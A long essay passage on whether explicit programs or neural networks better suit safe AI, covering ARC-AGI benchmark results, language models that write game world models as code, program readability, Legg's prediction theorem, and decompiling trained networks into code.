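Nguyen and Trinh used a different method to get their best score, 56.67%. They used a reasoning model with 125 billion weights and a tool for checking programs, after removing parts of the network to run it efficiently on the competition's hardware. They also had a smaller reasoning model answer directly and then write a program. If the program reproduced the examples, its output served as a second answer, which was usually right. That system scored 44.03%, up from an initial 26.81%, and most of the improvement came from changes to how it ran, including the program step.

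Chen's winning score of 91.25% is harder to interpret. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test, but doesn't say which of these Chen's system used, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports only the score. Neither description is enough to credit the result to program search. All the winning systems are open source, so people could find out by running Chen's system with its program search turned off, if it has one, and then with any training on individual puzzles turned off.

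### Is the program only an output format?

In 2024, readers of Greenblatt's post argued about what accounted for its result. One reported Chollet's view that sampling programs and checking them with an interpreter is program synthesis, with the language model providing the intuition about where to search. Another replied that if any system with a Python interpreter qualifies, it isn't very interesting to claim that such systems are necessary. The exchange produced a test of that claim, which would be false if a language model scored highly by taking the puzzles as prompts and simply returning the answers.

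By that test, the claim is false. In the experiments of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 93 of the 120 public puzzles of version 2 when it gave its answers directly. When it had to write a program instead, it solved 68 with the best set-up. That set-up used a language of 91 functions, which language models had helped to write from an analysis of the training puzzles. Samples in ordinary Python did better than samples in this language at every budget. The model directly solved 21 puzzles that no program-writing set-up solved in either language.

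The system found a program that reproduced every example for 106 of the 120 puzzles, more than it solved directly. Many of these programs had captured the wrong rule. If the largest shape in every example is also the one furthest left, a program that recolours the leftmost shape reproduces them all, even when the intended rule is to recolour the largest. More search did not help with this, as quadrupling the search limits changed no outcome in the 188 cases where the search had reached them.

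Direct answers also required fewer model calls. With one answer for each test grid, the model needed 1.39 calls per puzzle, while the set-ups that wrote programs needed at least 3.23 to match or beat that score. Direct answers can involve a kind of search too, since the model reasons in words first and can consider and reject several rules. The experiment therefore compares search over programs with whatever search the model does in words.

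A short evolutionary search over programs, starting from one or two that the model had already written, still solved about nine more puzzles than those programs did by themselves. It made no further calls to the model and typically took seven seconds. Nine puzzles were solved only with a program, although some of these may be luck, since 14 different set-ups had a chance at each puzzle. Because programs can be checked, the system could also stop early, which saved up to half of its budget.

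So these systems succeed mostly because of the network, but the programs also contribute. Greenblatt pointed out that "if you did best-of-6k for random python programs, this would not work", and the evolutionary search solved nothing without a language model. But Li and colleagues found that programs and direct answers succeeded on different puzzles, and FunSearch needed its checker to identify the good ideas among the many it generated.

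This makes the classification premise false as the critic usually states it. Program search with a language model does not depend on a hand-written language, and it improves with more computation, mainly because more computation produces better networks. But the critic now has a better argument, because anyone who can train such a network can also let it answer directly, which works better on these puzzles. Requiring a program then looks like a handicap that people impose for the sake of safety.

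How serious this handicap is depends on whether it grows with computation. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment of Li and colleagues with networks of several sizes. At each size, one copy of the network would write programs and the other would answer directly. Both would have the same training data and the same total computation, including the search, and the test puzzles would be hidden. If both copies gained equally from each tenfold increase in computation, program search would be scaling as well as direct answering, even if it stayed somewhat behind. If the gap kept widening, the bitter lesson would apply to the requirement to write a program itself.

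When Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues repeated their experiment with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, the lead of direct answers over programs grew to more than 30 puzzles at every budget. This is only a first hint, because two models from one company are not enough to establish a trend. The public puzzles may also have been in either model's training data, which could help direct answers more than programs.

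## Language models that write an environment's rules as code

In versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI, the solver gets all the information about a puzzle at the start, but an AI that acts in the world has to learn what its actions do and then plan with that knowledge. In several recent systems, a language model writes this knowledge as a program that predicts the effect of each action. The system corrects the program when a prediction is wrong, and plans by simulating actions in it. Such a program is the kind of world model that Ruthenis's agenda and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* both depend on, so these systems are closer to the safety proposal than the puzzle solvers are.

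They also need less help with the specification, because every action adds an example (the situation before, the action and the situation after) without anyone having to supply the right answer.

### One game, step by step

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) illustrates the method with ft09, a simple ARC-AGI-3 game. The screen shows answer squares next to goal squares. Clicking an answer square changes it to the next colour in a fixed order. Marks on the goal squares show which colour each answer square should be, and the player completes the level when every answer square has the right colour. The solver starts without knowing any of this and can click on any of 4,096 cells.

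Suppose the order is red, blue, green and then red again. The loop might run like this:

1. The solver clicks on a red square, which turns blue, and the system records the grid before and after.
2. Code that the language model has written divides the grid into objects, such as squares with a position and a colour.
3. The language model writes a Python function that predicts the next state. After one click, "the clicked square turns blue" fits everything so far.
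4. The solver clicks on the same square again and it turns green. The system replays all recorded actions through the function, finds the mismatch and returns it to the language model, which changes the rule to "the clicked square takes the next colour".
5. When the function reproduces the whole record, a planner tries out clicks inside it until it finds a sequence that should complete the level.
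6. The solver plays that sequence in the real game and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

In later levels, a click can also change nearby squares. The old function then fails, and the language model has to add the new effect. People find such levels hard because each click can undo an earlier one, but a planner can try every combination. With three colours, three clicks on the same square cancel out, and the order of clicks doesn't matter, so nine squares give 3^9 = 19,683 combinations. A computer can test them all in a moment without making a move in the real game, and ARC-AGI-3 counts only those moves.

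The language model must also guess the goal and write it as a second function. A wrong guess can still help, because if the planner reaches a state that the function counts as a win and nothing happens, the system learns that the goal is something else.

A program could pass the replay test by copying the answers from the record. OPINE-World therefore rejects code that refers to the file of recorded moves, and a separate critic occasionally checks the code for constants that fit only one layout. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that a passing program may still be wrong about anything the solver hasn't tried. This matters for safety because the untested situations may be the dangerous ones.

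### Hundreds of small programs

WorldCoder (2024) wrote its whole world model as one Python program, which worked in simple grid worlds. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) wanted to model Atari video games, for which one large program is hard to find and repair. The games are also too complicated to predict perfectly, so a test that accepts only perfect predictions would reject good programs along with useless ones.

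PoE-World instead asks a language model for hundreds of small programs, each of which covers one regularity. One might state that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing left on a platform gives the player a horizontal velocity of −2. The system treats each program as an expert that assigns a probability to every possible value. The predicted value gets a high probability and the others get low ones. If the rule doesn't apply, all values are equally likely. The system then combines the experts by multiplication:

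p(next value) ∝ p₁(next value)^w₁ × p₂(next value)^w₂ × …

Each exponent w is a weight that reflects how much its expert should count in the combined prediction. Suppose the velocity can only be −2 or 0, and the player presses left beside a wall. The "pressing left" expert gives −2 a probability of 0.9 and has a weight of 1. A "walls stop movement" expert gives 0 a probability of 0.9 and has a weight of 3. The product for −2 is 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009, and for 0 it is 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729. Dividing each product by their sum gives a probability of about 99% that the player stays still.

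A gradient-based optimiser, like those used to train neural networks, sets the weights to make the recorded play as probable as possible, and the system deletes experts with very low weights. The language model searches for the rules, a task that gradient descent does badly.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave PoE-World less than a minute of play from Pong and from Montezuma's Revenge, followed by at most 3,000 steps of practice. In Pong, which ends at 21 points, PoE-World lost by an average of 12 points, WorldCoder by 17, and a language model that chose its moves directly by 20. PPO, a standard method for training a neural network by trial and error, lost by 21 after 100,000 steps. But it overtook PoE-World after more than a million steps, and after 20 million it won by 17. The programs lost their advantage once the network had enough data, as Sutton would expect.

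In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must cross a room full of hazards to reach a key. Only PoE-World ever reached it. PPO failed even after 20 million steps, but the comparison favours PoE-World, which had a demonstration of how ladders and skulls work, while PPO had to discover this by chance. WorldCoder had the same demonstration and still failed. Its program had fewer than 100 lines and predicted that the player could fly, while PoE-World's had more than 4,000 lines and captured how platforms and ladders limit movement. PoE-World also reached the key in a rearranged version of the game without a new demonstration.

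Its world model was still rough. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model correctly predicted the whole next state for only 31% of test frames. The planner succeeded in five of nine attempts at the game, but in only two without extra rules that excluded physically impossible scenes.

### From pixels to objects

PoE-World learned from a list of the objects in each frame, with their positions and velocities, rather than from the screen itself. The program that produced these lists, OCAtari, was unreliable, and the researchers had to repair it by hand for each game, which is why they tested PoE-World on only two.

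A program that encodes a game's rules works with named objects, so a rule about touching skulls is useful only if something has already identified which pixels are the skull. If a detector merges the player with a ladder, every rule about the player gets the wrong input. A neural network can take in the raw pixels instead, and a few unusual ones will often change its output only slightly.

The set of objects can also change. The program has no rules for a new kind of object and may not even have a variable to store it in. When an object disappears behind another and something similar emerges, the program must determine whether it is the same object. In their conference slides, Piriyakulkij and colleagues note that "not everything is nice objects" and suggest adding neural parts to capture fine detail. Neural world models make other mistakes. One, Diamond, predicted that players would walk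 through walls even after almost 100 hours of observations.

OPINE-World makes the division into objects part of the code that the language model writes and revises. It also keeps a tally to show where the division or the rules need work. Suppose that pressing right has moved the player six times and done nothing four times. The game has no randomness, so the description of the situation must be missing something. For each group of cases, the system calculates

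uncertainty = 1 − (count of the most common result) / (number of observations + 1).

The uncertainty for the ten cases together is 1 − 6/11, or 0.45. Once the language model adds the question "is there a wall on the right?", the cases split into six that moved and four that stayed. Their uncertainties are 0.14 and 0.20, and they fall further with each consistent result. The system steers the solver towards actions whose results are still mixed or rare. It also keeps notes in English for guesses too vague to program.

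With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the 25 public games and completed 20 of them. Without the tally, it scored 58.2% and completed 12, often failing because the solver repeated familiar moves and never found the one it needed. Courtis and colleagues give the language model's score on its own as 1.5%, but this appears to come from a different, harder set of games. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports 4.9% on the public games, which is still far below OPINE-World's score.

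Courtis and colleagues also varied how the language model had to organise its code. Here, too, imposing people's ideas about how to arrange knowledge made the results worse. Predictions were worst when the model had to write a separate set of rules for each type of object, because many effects involve several objects at once. Programmers might expect this structure to work well, but it also made early mistakes about the types very hard to repair. The best version tracked objects separately but let the language model write their interactions together.

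The games are much simpler than a camera image, with sharp edges and no chance events. Courtis and colleagues expect that random or continuous environments would require significant extensions to the method.

### ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2026

In May the best general models scored only 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July a system called Schema had existing language models follow a routine much like the one above, in which they identified the objects, wrote the rules as a program and tested it against past moves. Schema's developers reported 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a passage of their announcement quoted by the online commenter westurner. They reran any game with a score below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and counted the better score.

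GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the same games in the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed part of this low score to how the setup handled the model's memory. The setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of dropping its oldest moves. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

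A program in a file is also a form of memory, because a solver that has written down how clicks work doesn't have to rediscover it. Some of Schema's gain may have come from remembering. The two settings account for 25 of the 82 points between GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score and its score with Schema. Better memory alone evidently didn't produce the whole gain for this model, but the other 57 points can't all be credited to the programs, since Schema also allowed second runs and its developers could study the public games.

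GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard setup, which by then let a model carry forward notes of its choice. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which does much the same as OpenAI's two settings. Neither setup included an instruction to write a program.

| Language model and setup | Public games | Semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning kept and history compacted | 38.3% | – |
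| GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema | 95.35% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | – | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | – | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | – | 99.9% |

Schema's scores come from the public games, and Astra's from the semi-private ones. Anyone can play the public games and adjust a system to them, while the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish the semi-private games. The foundation also deliberately made the public games easier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost twice as high on them as on the semi-private games, and Opus 4.8 more than three times as high. Schema has no reported score on the semi-private games, so nobody knows whether it would have beaten Astra's 62.7%.

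A setup tuned on known games may not do as well on new ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made setup, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Schema's routine is more general, since the language model works out each game's rules itself, but only a test on hidden games could show whether it does as well on new ones.

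Astra's 99.9% also isn't comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% because the setups differ, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The comparable figures are the standard scores on semi-private games, which rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. Other companies had caught up by November, when ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, without naming the setups.

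This looks like a fast version of the pattern Sutton describes. People designed a routine that gave a large gain, and within about two months a more capable general model did very well without it. A critic of explicit programs could cite this case alongside chess and Go, but the critic's conclusion would follow only if Astra had also stopped using explicit rules.

### Rules that models write unprompted

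ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, with the mechanics as explicit logical rules, and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of the game and planning moves. Claude Opus 5 had already done something similar in July. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections. The standard setup provides no tools for running code, so these models used symbolic notation instead.

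Models write and run code when they are able to. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a setup that gave Opus 5 only general tools for searching files and running commands. Opus 5 searched its own game logs and wrote and ran Python scripts to check its ideas. Faisal reports that the best entry in the first half of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition was a small open model that also played by writing and running Python.

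General models made the prescribed routine unnecessary, but they kept writing explicit rules without being told to. This considerably weakens the critic's reading, because if explicit rules only compensated for the limits of weak models, stronger models should have stopped using them.

However, TNW reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning was set to "none". If it wrote out no rules in those runs, most of its skill at these games must be in its weights. But it may have written them in its ordinary replies, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

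Safety also depends on how a system uses the rules it writes. OPINE-World's planner runs the code, so anyone who reads it can see which predictions a plan depends on. Astra's network reads its shorthand as notes before choosing a move, but nothing forces the move to follow from them. The adapter also stores Astra's reasoning in a form that ARC Prize calls opaque, so the highest-scoring setup gives people less to inspect than Schema's programs would.

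Developers could insist that the plan come from code that people can inspect. On the static puzzles of version 2, Gemini models solved fewer tasks under a similar requirement. On the public games of version 3, the requirement seems to lower scores very little. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, which can have a separate builder write an executable world model, at 100%. It lists baseline1, which always plans through a Python world model, at 99.0% for $400. Astra's best run cost $18,817, but it was on the semi-private games, so the prices aren't directly comparable. Still, trying out moves inside a program requires no calls to a language model.

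Programs may suit these games better than the puzzles because a plan can take dozens of moves. A program can apply the same rules exactly at every step, and each real move is another chance to find a mistake in them. But writing a program does not guarantee success. Polyphony, which also builds its knowledge of each game as readable Python files, scored 19.8%, and DreamTeam scored 38.1% and cost $18,000.

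The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 are at or near 100%, so it can no longer show whether programs still help the strongest models. Weaker models have more room to improve. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. Testing the strongest models would require an environment they can't yet master, preferably one with noise and camera images, because the rules of such environments are the hardest to write as code.

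## Whether programs found by machine would stay readable

People wrote the games in ARC-AGI-3 as code, so a language model that works out a game's rules can usually write them as a readable program. An advanced AI, however, would have to model a world that nobody programmed. A general search may keep finding better programs as computation grows, but nothing steers it toward programs that people can understand.

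### How much of the complexity comes from the world

In a 2025 comment on *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Steven Byrnes asked whether the AI's source code directly contains facts such as "tires are usually black". If it does, people must have written down every such fact, as Cyc's staff tried to do, and the code will be horribly complicated because the world is complicated. If it doesn't, the code must describe a procedure that learns these facts by itself. That procedure may be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, which Yudkowsky has always considered inscrutable.

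A supporter of explicit programs can reply that the system could store what it learns as code too. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* gives a reason to doubt that this would help much. 1a3orn argues that networks are hard to interpret because of what they learn, not because they consist of matrices, which are tables of numbers. An image model represents lines and curves and combines them into eyes and faces. A text model has to represent everything people write about, including things that could never exist. 1a3orn therefore predicted that any system that matched GPT-4 at predicting text would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever it was made of.

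Some evidence supports this prediction. By 2023 researchers had worked out exactly how a few small networks did simple arithmetic, found a neuron that responded to Catholicism, and edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. People can evidently understand matrices when the content is simple enough. But nobody can test the prediction directly until something other than a neural network predicts text as well as GPT-4 did.

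Wyeth adds that a short learning algorithm may not even reveal what the finished system is trying to do. In the first stage of training, a language model's objective is a single formula that rewards it for predicting the next fragment of text. The trained network may still pursue something else, because training selects for good predictions and not for any particular way of producing them. Wyeth suspects that the simplest algorithms for intelligence would have the same problem, and concludes that safety has to be designed in.

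### Legg's theorem

Wyeth's essay relies partly on a theorem from Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). The theorem is about endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that takes the symbols so far and guesses the next one, and it has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least *n*, give or take a constant, and that a predictor only slightly more complex than this is enough.

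The proof shows that for any predictor, we can build a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. Suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. If we make each symbol the opposite of its guess, we get the simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong. A better predictor would predict the alternation, but we can build another sequence to defeat that one in the same way. The program that generates such a sequence consists of a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its guesses, so every simple predictor fails on some sequence that is at most slightly more complex than the predictor itself.

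This strong result supports the critic less than it may appear to, because it applies only to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, including sequences built to defeat them. Some simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that is all zeros from some point on, however complex its beginning.

Legg also proved that one small predictor can learn every sequence whose first *n* symbols can be generated by a program in at most 2^*n* steps. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute, and there is no obvious reason why our world should produce them. But the small predictor is useless in practice, because it runs every program up to a certain length and after 100 symbols would need about 10^60 steps to make its next guess. Legg notes that a similar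 theorem holds if complexity includes running time, so a very general predictor must be long or slow. Since an AI has to be fast, its program may have to be long.

The theorem also concerns a different kind of complexity from the one in Byrnes's question. A predictor in Legg's sense is the whole learner before it has received any data, so what it learns from the sequence doesn't count towards its complexity. Legg describes the extra complexity as special information that a predictor can't learn from observation alone, but an AI can learn the colour of tires by looking. A simpler argument is enough for Byrnes's case. A system that has learned a billion facts, none of which follows from the others, has to store them all somewhere.

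### Large programs that people can understand

A large system can still be readable. When a commenter on *Research Agenda* raised Legg's theorem, Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people can use it because they look up only the part they need.

Some very large programs can be understood one part at a time. The Unity game engine models how objects move and collide, Pixar's RenderMan calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz simulates how a disease spreads around the world. Few people, if any, understand every line of such a program, but somebody who wants to know how Unity handles collisions can study that part and ignore most of the rest.

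These programs are readable partly because the programmers expected other people to maintain them, an expectation that plays no part in an automatic search. They also cover subjects where science or engineering had already supplied the concepts. Much of an advanced AI's knowledge would fall outside such subjects. A good mathematician has a sense of which method to try on a new problem, and most adults can tell when a remark would be rude. People with these skills can't write them down as rules, so it is unclear what a readable module for either skill would contain.

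But people may not need to read everything. If the AI's goal is a separate piece of code, as in OPINE-World, they could focus on that and on the few predictions that a dangerous plan would depend on. This helps only if the goal uses concepts that people can check, and a concept like "harm" is hard to check.

Another reply is that people can restrict how the search builds its programs. Security engineers prefer to build software in a way that makes it easy to prove safe, because it is often hopeless to prove anything about an arbitrary program afterwards. A famous example takes a whole number above zero and repeats a simple step:

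```
while n is not 1:
    if n is even:  n = n / 2
    else:          n = 3 * n + 1
```

A short program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, the values are 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the program stops. For more than 80 years mathematicians could not prove that it stops for every starting number. Anyone can read the program, but reading it doesn't tell them whether it will always stop. A commenter on Wyeth's essay made the same point about AI, that a transparent structure may not make the behaviour transparent.

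A designer can avoid this problem by choosing a language in which the number of times each loop runs is fixed in advance. Every program in that language will stop, however strange it looks, so nobody has to prove this case by case. But the search may miss the best solutions. When AlphaEvolve wrote its decoders in a special language of 38 operations, the best decoder failed more than twice as often as the best one in ordinary Python.

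### What names contribute

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that symbolic models look readable mainly because people have labelled them. His example is a small diagram of causes. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics doesn't depend on these words at all, and would be the same if random strings replaced them. The greenhouse program would then look like this:

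```
if q7:             v2 = 0
else if k1 or m4:  v2 = 1
else:              v2 = 0
```

Wentworth sees interpretability as the problem of connecting the symbols inside a model to things in the world, which he considers as hard for a variable named `q7` as for a neuron. He also suggests that labels can do harm, because people know they don't understand an unlabelled neuron but may assume that a variable called "tree" really represents trees.

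The scrambled program is still easier to work with than the network's four numbers. A reader can see that `q7` overrides the other two conditions, and can prove that `v2` is never 1 when `q7` is true. They can find out that the rule is about rain by tracing `q7` to a sensor on the roof. But a concept that a machine has built from millions of camera images has no sensor of its own, so its meaning can't be found this way.

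A reader who mostly agreed with Wentworth thought the title went too far, because the number of unlabelled parts also matters. A model with five such parts is plainly easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same job, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, people will probably understand neither.

*Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) measured how much names matter for programs found by machine. It used programs by DreamCoder, which numbers its functions instead of naming them. One of these programs sorts a list in an odd way. To find the third-smallest number, it collects every number that has fewer than three smaller ones, then takes the largest of those. It does the same for each position. The program is correct, but a programmer would normally call the built-in sorting function.

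Eighteen students who had shown they could write a simple Python program tried to explain four such programs. Each student got two with names from an ordinary language model and two with names from an improved system. The average score for understanding was 18% with the ordinary names and 76% with the improved ones. Of the 12 ordinary names the students saw, four were nonsense and eight were misleading. For three of the four programs, nobody who had these names worked out what the functions were for. Some students noticed that a name didn't fit the code but trusted the name anyway.

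This supports Wentworth's view that much of a program's readability comes from its labels, and his warning about wrong ones. The study compared good names with bad ones, so it doesn't show how well people would have done with no names. Even with good names, students found the programs unnatural and needed effort to follow them. A student who couldn't explain one function often couldn't explain the functions that used it either, so it may not be possible to understand a large program part by part if some of the basic parts are obscure.

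A machine also produced the improved names. Nazari and colleagues gave a language model each function's code and examples of what the function did during a run, and the model suggested a name. A second model then had to write a new function from only that name and the types of its input and output. The system kept the name if the new function could replace the old one without breaking the program on its examples. The share of names that matched an expert's rose from 24% to 79%, although the system gave no answer for about a quarter of the functions.

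This test is a partial answer to Wentworth, because it checks a label against the behaviour of the code, but only on the cases in the examples. In one run, the second model wrote a function to find the largest number in a list. The function would fail on a list of negative numbers, but it passed because the examples included no such list.

These experiments used GPT-3.5, and the programs came from a search that used no information about how people write code. When a language model writes the program, as in Schema, the names and layout normally resemble those in the human code it was trained on. That should help readers a lot, as long as the names are accurate.

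Older evidence also suggests that people can learn from programs found by machine. *Refinement Type Directed Search for Meta-Interpretive-Learning of Higher-Order Logic Programs* (2021) cites a 2018 report by Muggleton and colleagues that logic programs learned from data could help people understand the data better than studying it unaided.

### A short description in a language people know

Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* requires the result to be readable. The machine could learn in any way, but it would have to output its model of the world as a very short description in a language such as Python.

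He expects the shortest description to be well organised because he thinks the world itself is well organised. People understand an economy through companies and governments, and a body through organs and cells. At each level, a summary is enough for most purposes. An engineer who knows the temperature and pressure of a gas can ignore its individual molecules. A description that states each shared fact once, at the right level, is shorter than one that repeats it for every molecule, so strong compression should find these levels.

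Ruthenis accepts the worry that the best concepts for describing the world may not be ones humans use. The description might begin by defining a new language and then use it for everything else. But it would have to define that language in Python, as briefly as possible, and he expects such a definition to be a chain of simple steps. Readers could follow the chain one term at a time, much as they would learn new physics from a textbook.

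He also claims that readability adds only a fixed amount to a program's length. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in another by adding an interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on the program. Legg uses the same standard result, which is why his theorem holds only up to a constant.

The result is correct, but it guarantees only that some translation exists. The greenhouse network translates into Python perfectly:

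```
1.37*hot + 2.05*humid - 4.11*raining > 0.92
```

For a language model, the translation could be a short program that multiplies matrices, together with a file of several hundred billion weights. This is explicit code, but it is exactly as hard to understand as the network. The fixed extra length is the length of the short program. The result also limits only the length of the translation, not the time needed to find a readable one.

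Ruthenis answers that such a translation would be far too long. Every weight would add to the length of the description, so if the world has a simpler structure, a description that uses this structure will be shorter. The greenhouse example illustrates this on a very small scale. The line above has 37 characters even without spaces, while `(hot or humid) and not raining` has 30 with spaces included.

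But `hot|humid>raining` does the same thing in 17 characters. It treats true and false as 1 and 0, and checks whether "hot or humid" is greater than "raining". With one-letter names it shrinks to `a|b>c`. A search for the shortest description would choose this version, which no gardener could read. Names and comments make a description longer without changing what it predicts, so the search would remove them, even though they helped the students in Nazari's study. Ruthenis expects some trouble of this kind, and thinks practical adjustments could deal with it. For example, the search could count operations instead of characters, so that long names wouldn't count against a program. Even then, it would choose the version with `>`, which uses two operations instead of three.

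This also explains how Ruthenis can expect compression to reveal the structure of the world while Wyeth expects the fully compressed result to look like noise. Compression may well reveal that structure up to a point, by replacing a million separate observations with one law. Beyond that point, it removes the repetition and explanation that readers need. A textbook is much shorter than all the experiments behind it but much longer than a list of its equations. The agenda probably needs something like a textbook rather than the shortest possible description.

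Short descriptions are also hard to find. No algorithm can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, and in a plain search for a reasonably short one, the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Ruthenis argues that the human mind proves such descriptions can be found with a reasonable amount of computation, since people seem to understand the world through concepts that they can take apart. He concedes that some of our knowledge may be accessible only through intuition. People recognise cats without being able to state the rule, so our minds don't prove that a complete readable description exists.

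Ruthenis's plan divides the work into three problems. The system has to learn a high-level concept from many examples of its parts, recognise the same concept in a different form, and divide raw data into sets of examples that share a structure. In September 2025 he considered the theory of the first problem well developed, but he had no solid plan for the third. That problem is circular because learning concepts requires suitable sets of examples, and choosing those examples requires some concepts. One commenter thought the plan needed a revolution in methods for finding programs from data. Ruthenis replied that a car would also have looked like a revolution in horse breeding, and that he meant to use different tools. He hoped to finish in three to five years.

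### Turning trained networks into code

Another way to avoid the search is to train a neural network first and then convert what it has learned into a program. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed this in *Provably safe systems* as a route to AI with guaranteed safety. They argue that networks are powerful because gradient descent can improve them step by step, and that their inscrutability adds nothing to that power. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code should be able to implement it just as well.

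Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to convert a neural network's knowledge into code. The network could write down what it knows, as a physicist writes down the law of gravity. They worry that a system able to do this for everything it knows might already be as intelligent as people, in which case the safety method would come too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the first one's weights and extract the algorithms.

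In this plan, people don't have to read the resulting code. They write a specification, an AI finds a proof that the code meets it, and a simple program checks the proof. One such checker is only 300 lines of Python. The need for proofs may also lead to well-organised programs. If each extra step doubles the search for a proof, one proof of 100 steps takes about 600 trillion times as much searching as two proofs of 50 steps. A system that has to prove things about its programs will therefore succeed more often with programs that divide into separate parts, which people also tend to find easier to read.

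Tegmark also worked on an early test. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS, which automatically converts small networks into Python. MIPS looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights. It checks whether the network's internal states fall into separate clusters that could stand for whole numbers or bits. If they do, it searches for short formulas that describe how one state leads to the next.

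MIPS converted networks for 32 of 62 simple tasks. The benchmark excluded any task that the networks had not learned perfectly, so every failure was in the conversion. For adding binary numbers, MIPS rediscovered the usual method of carrying a digit. A proof tool confirmed, with some manual work, that the program was correct for numbers of any length, which testing the network could not have shown. But MIPS failed on some tasks that a programmer could solve in a few lines, such as finding the largest number so far. In some cases the network's states were too noisy to separate cleanly, and in others the network used continuous quantities where MIPS needed whole numbers.

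One of the successes also illustrates the readability problem. The task was to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the step that simplifies the weights, MIPS produced a correct Python program that kept five variables, with starting values such as 198 and 483, and updated one of them using the formula `b-c-d-e+x+480`. With that step, it produced a program that stored the last five numbers and added them. The two programs give the same answers. A network can represent the same calculation in many ways, and training usually produces a messy one, so a readable program depends on finding a tidier equivalent.

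In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) converted small transformers into programs in RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations mirror what a transformer does, such as choosing which earlier symbols to look at and averaging the information found there. They proved that a transformer of the type used in GPT-2 has an equivalent program in their version of RASP, provided that one step of its calculation can be simplified. They then removed parts that made little difference to the output and replaced tables of numbers with standard operations where possible.

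In one test, the transformer had to find the most frequent character in a string. The direct translation of a four-layer network had 16,201,616 lines. The simplified program had three lines, which count the characters and choose the most common one. This supports the objection to Ruthenis's fixed overhead, because the guaranteed translation was useless until another method had shortened it. But the result is also encouraging for him, because the network did contain a short program.

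Whether the method worked depended on how the network had learned its task. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs up to three times as long. For networks that could handle the longer inputs, the method succeeded on the algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting, and on 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed on similarly sized networks that could not handle them. So 1a3orn is only partly right that the complexity comes from the subject. All these tasks are easy to define, but a network that has learned a patchwork of shortcuts instead of the general rule can still be complicated.

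Such a failure could be useful for safety as a warning that a network may not have learned a general rule. The successes call for some caution, because Huang and colleagues counted a program as faithful if it matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. A reader could understand such a program perfectly and still be wrong about the network's output on up to one input in ten. Replacing the network with the program would avoid this, but then the program's own mistakes would matter. Some of the short programs also contained tables of numbers or operations that people could understand only by studying charts of their inputs and outputs.

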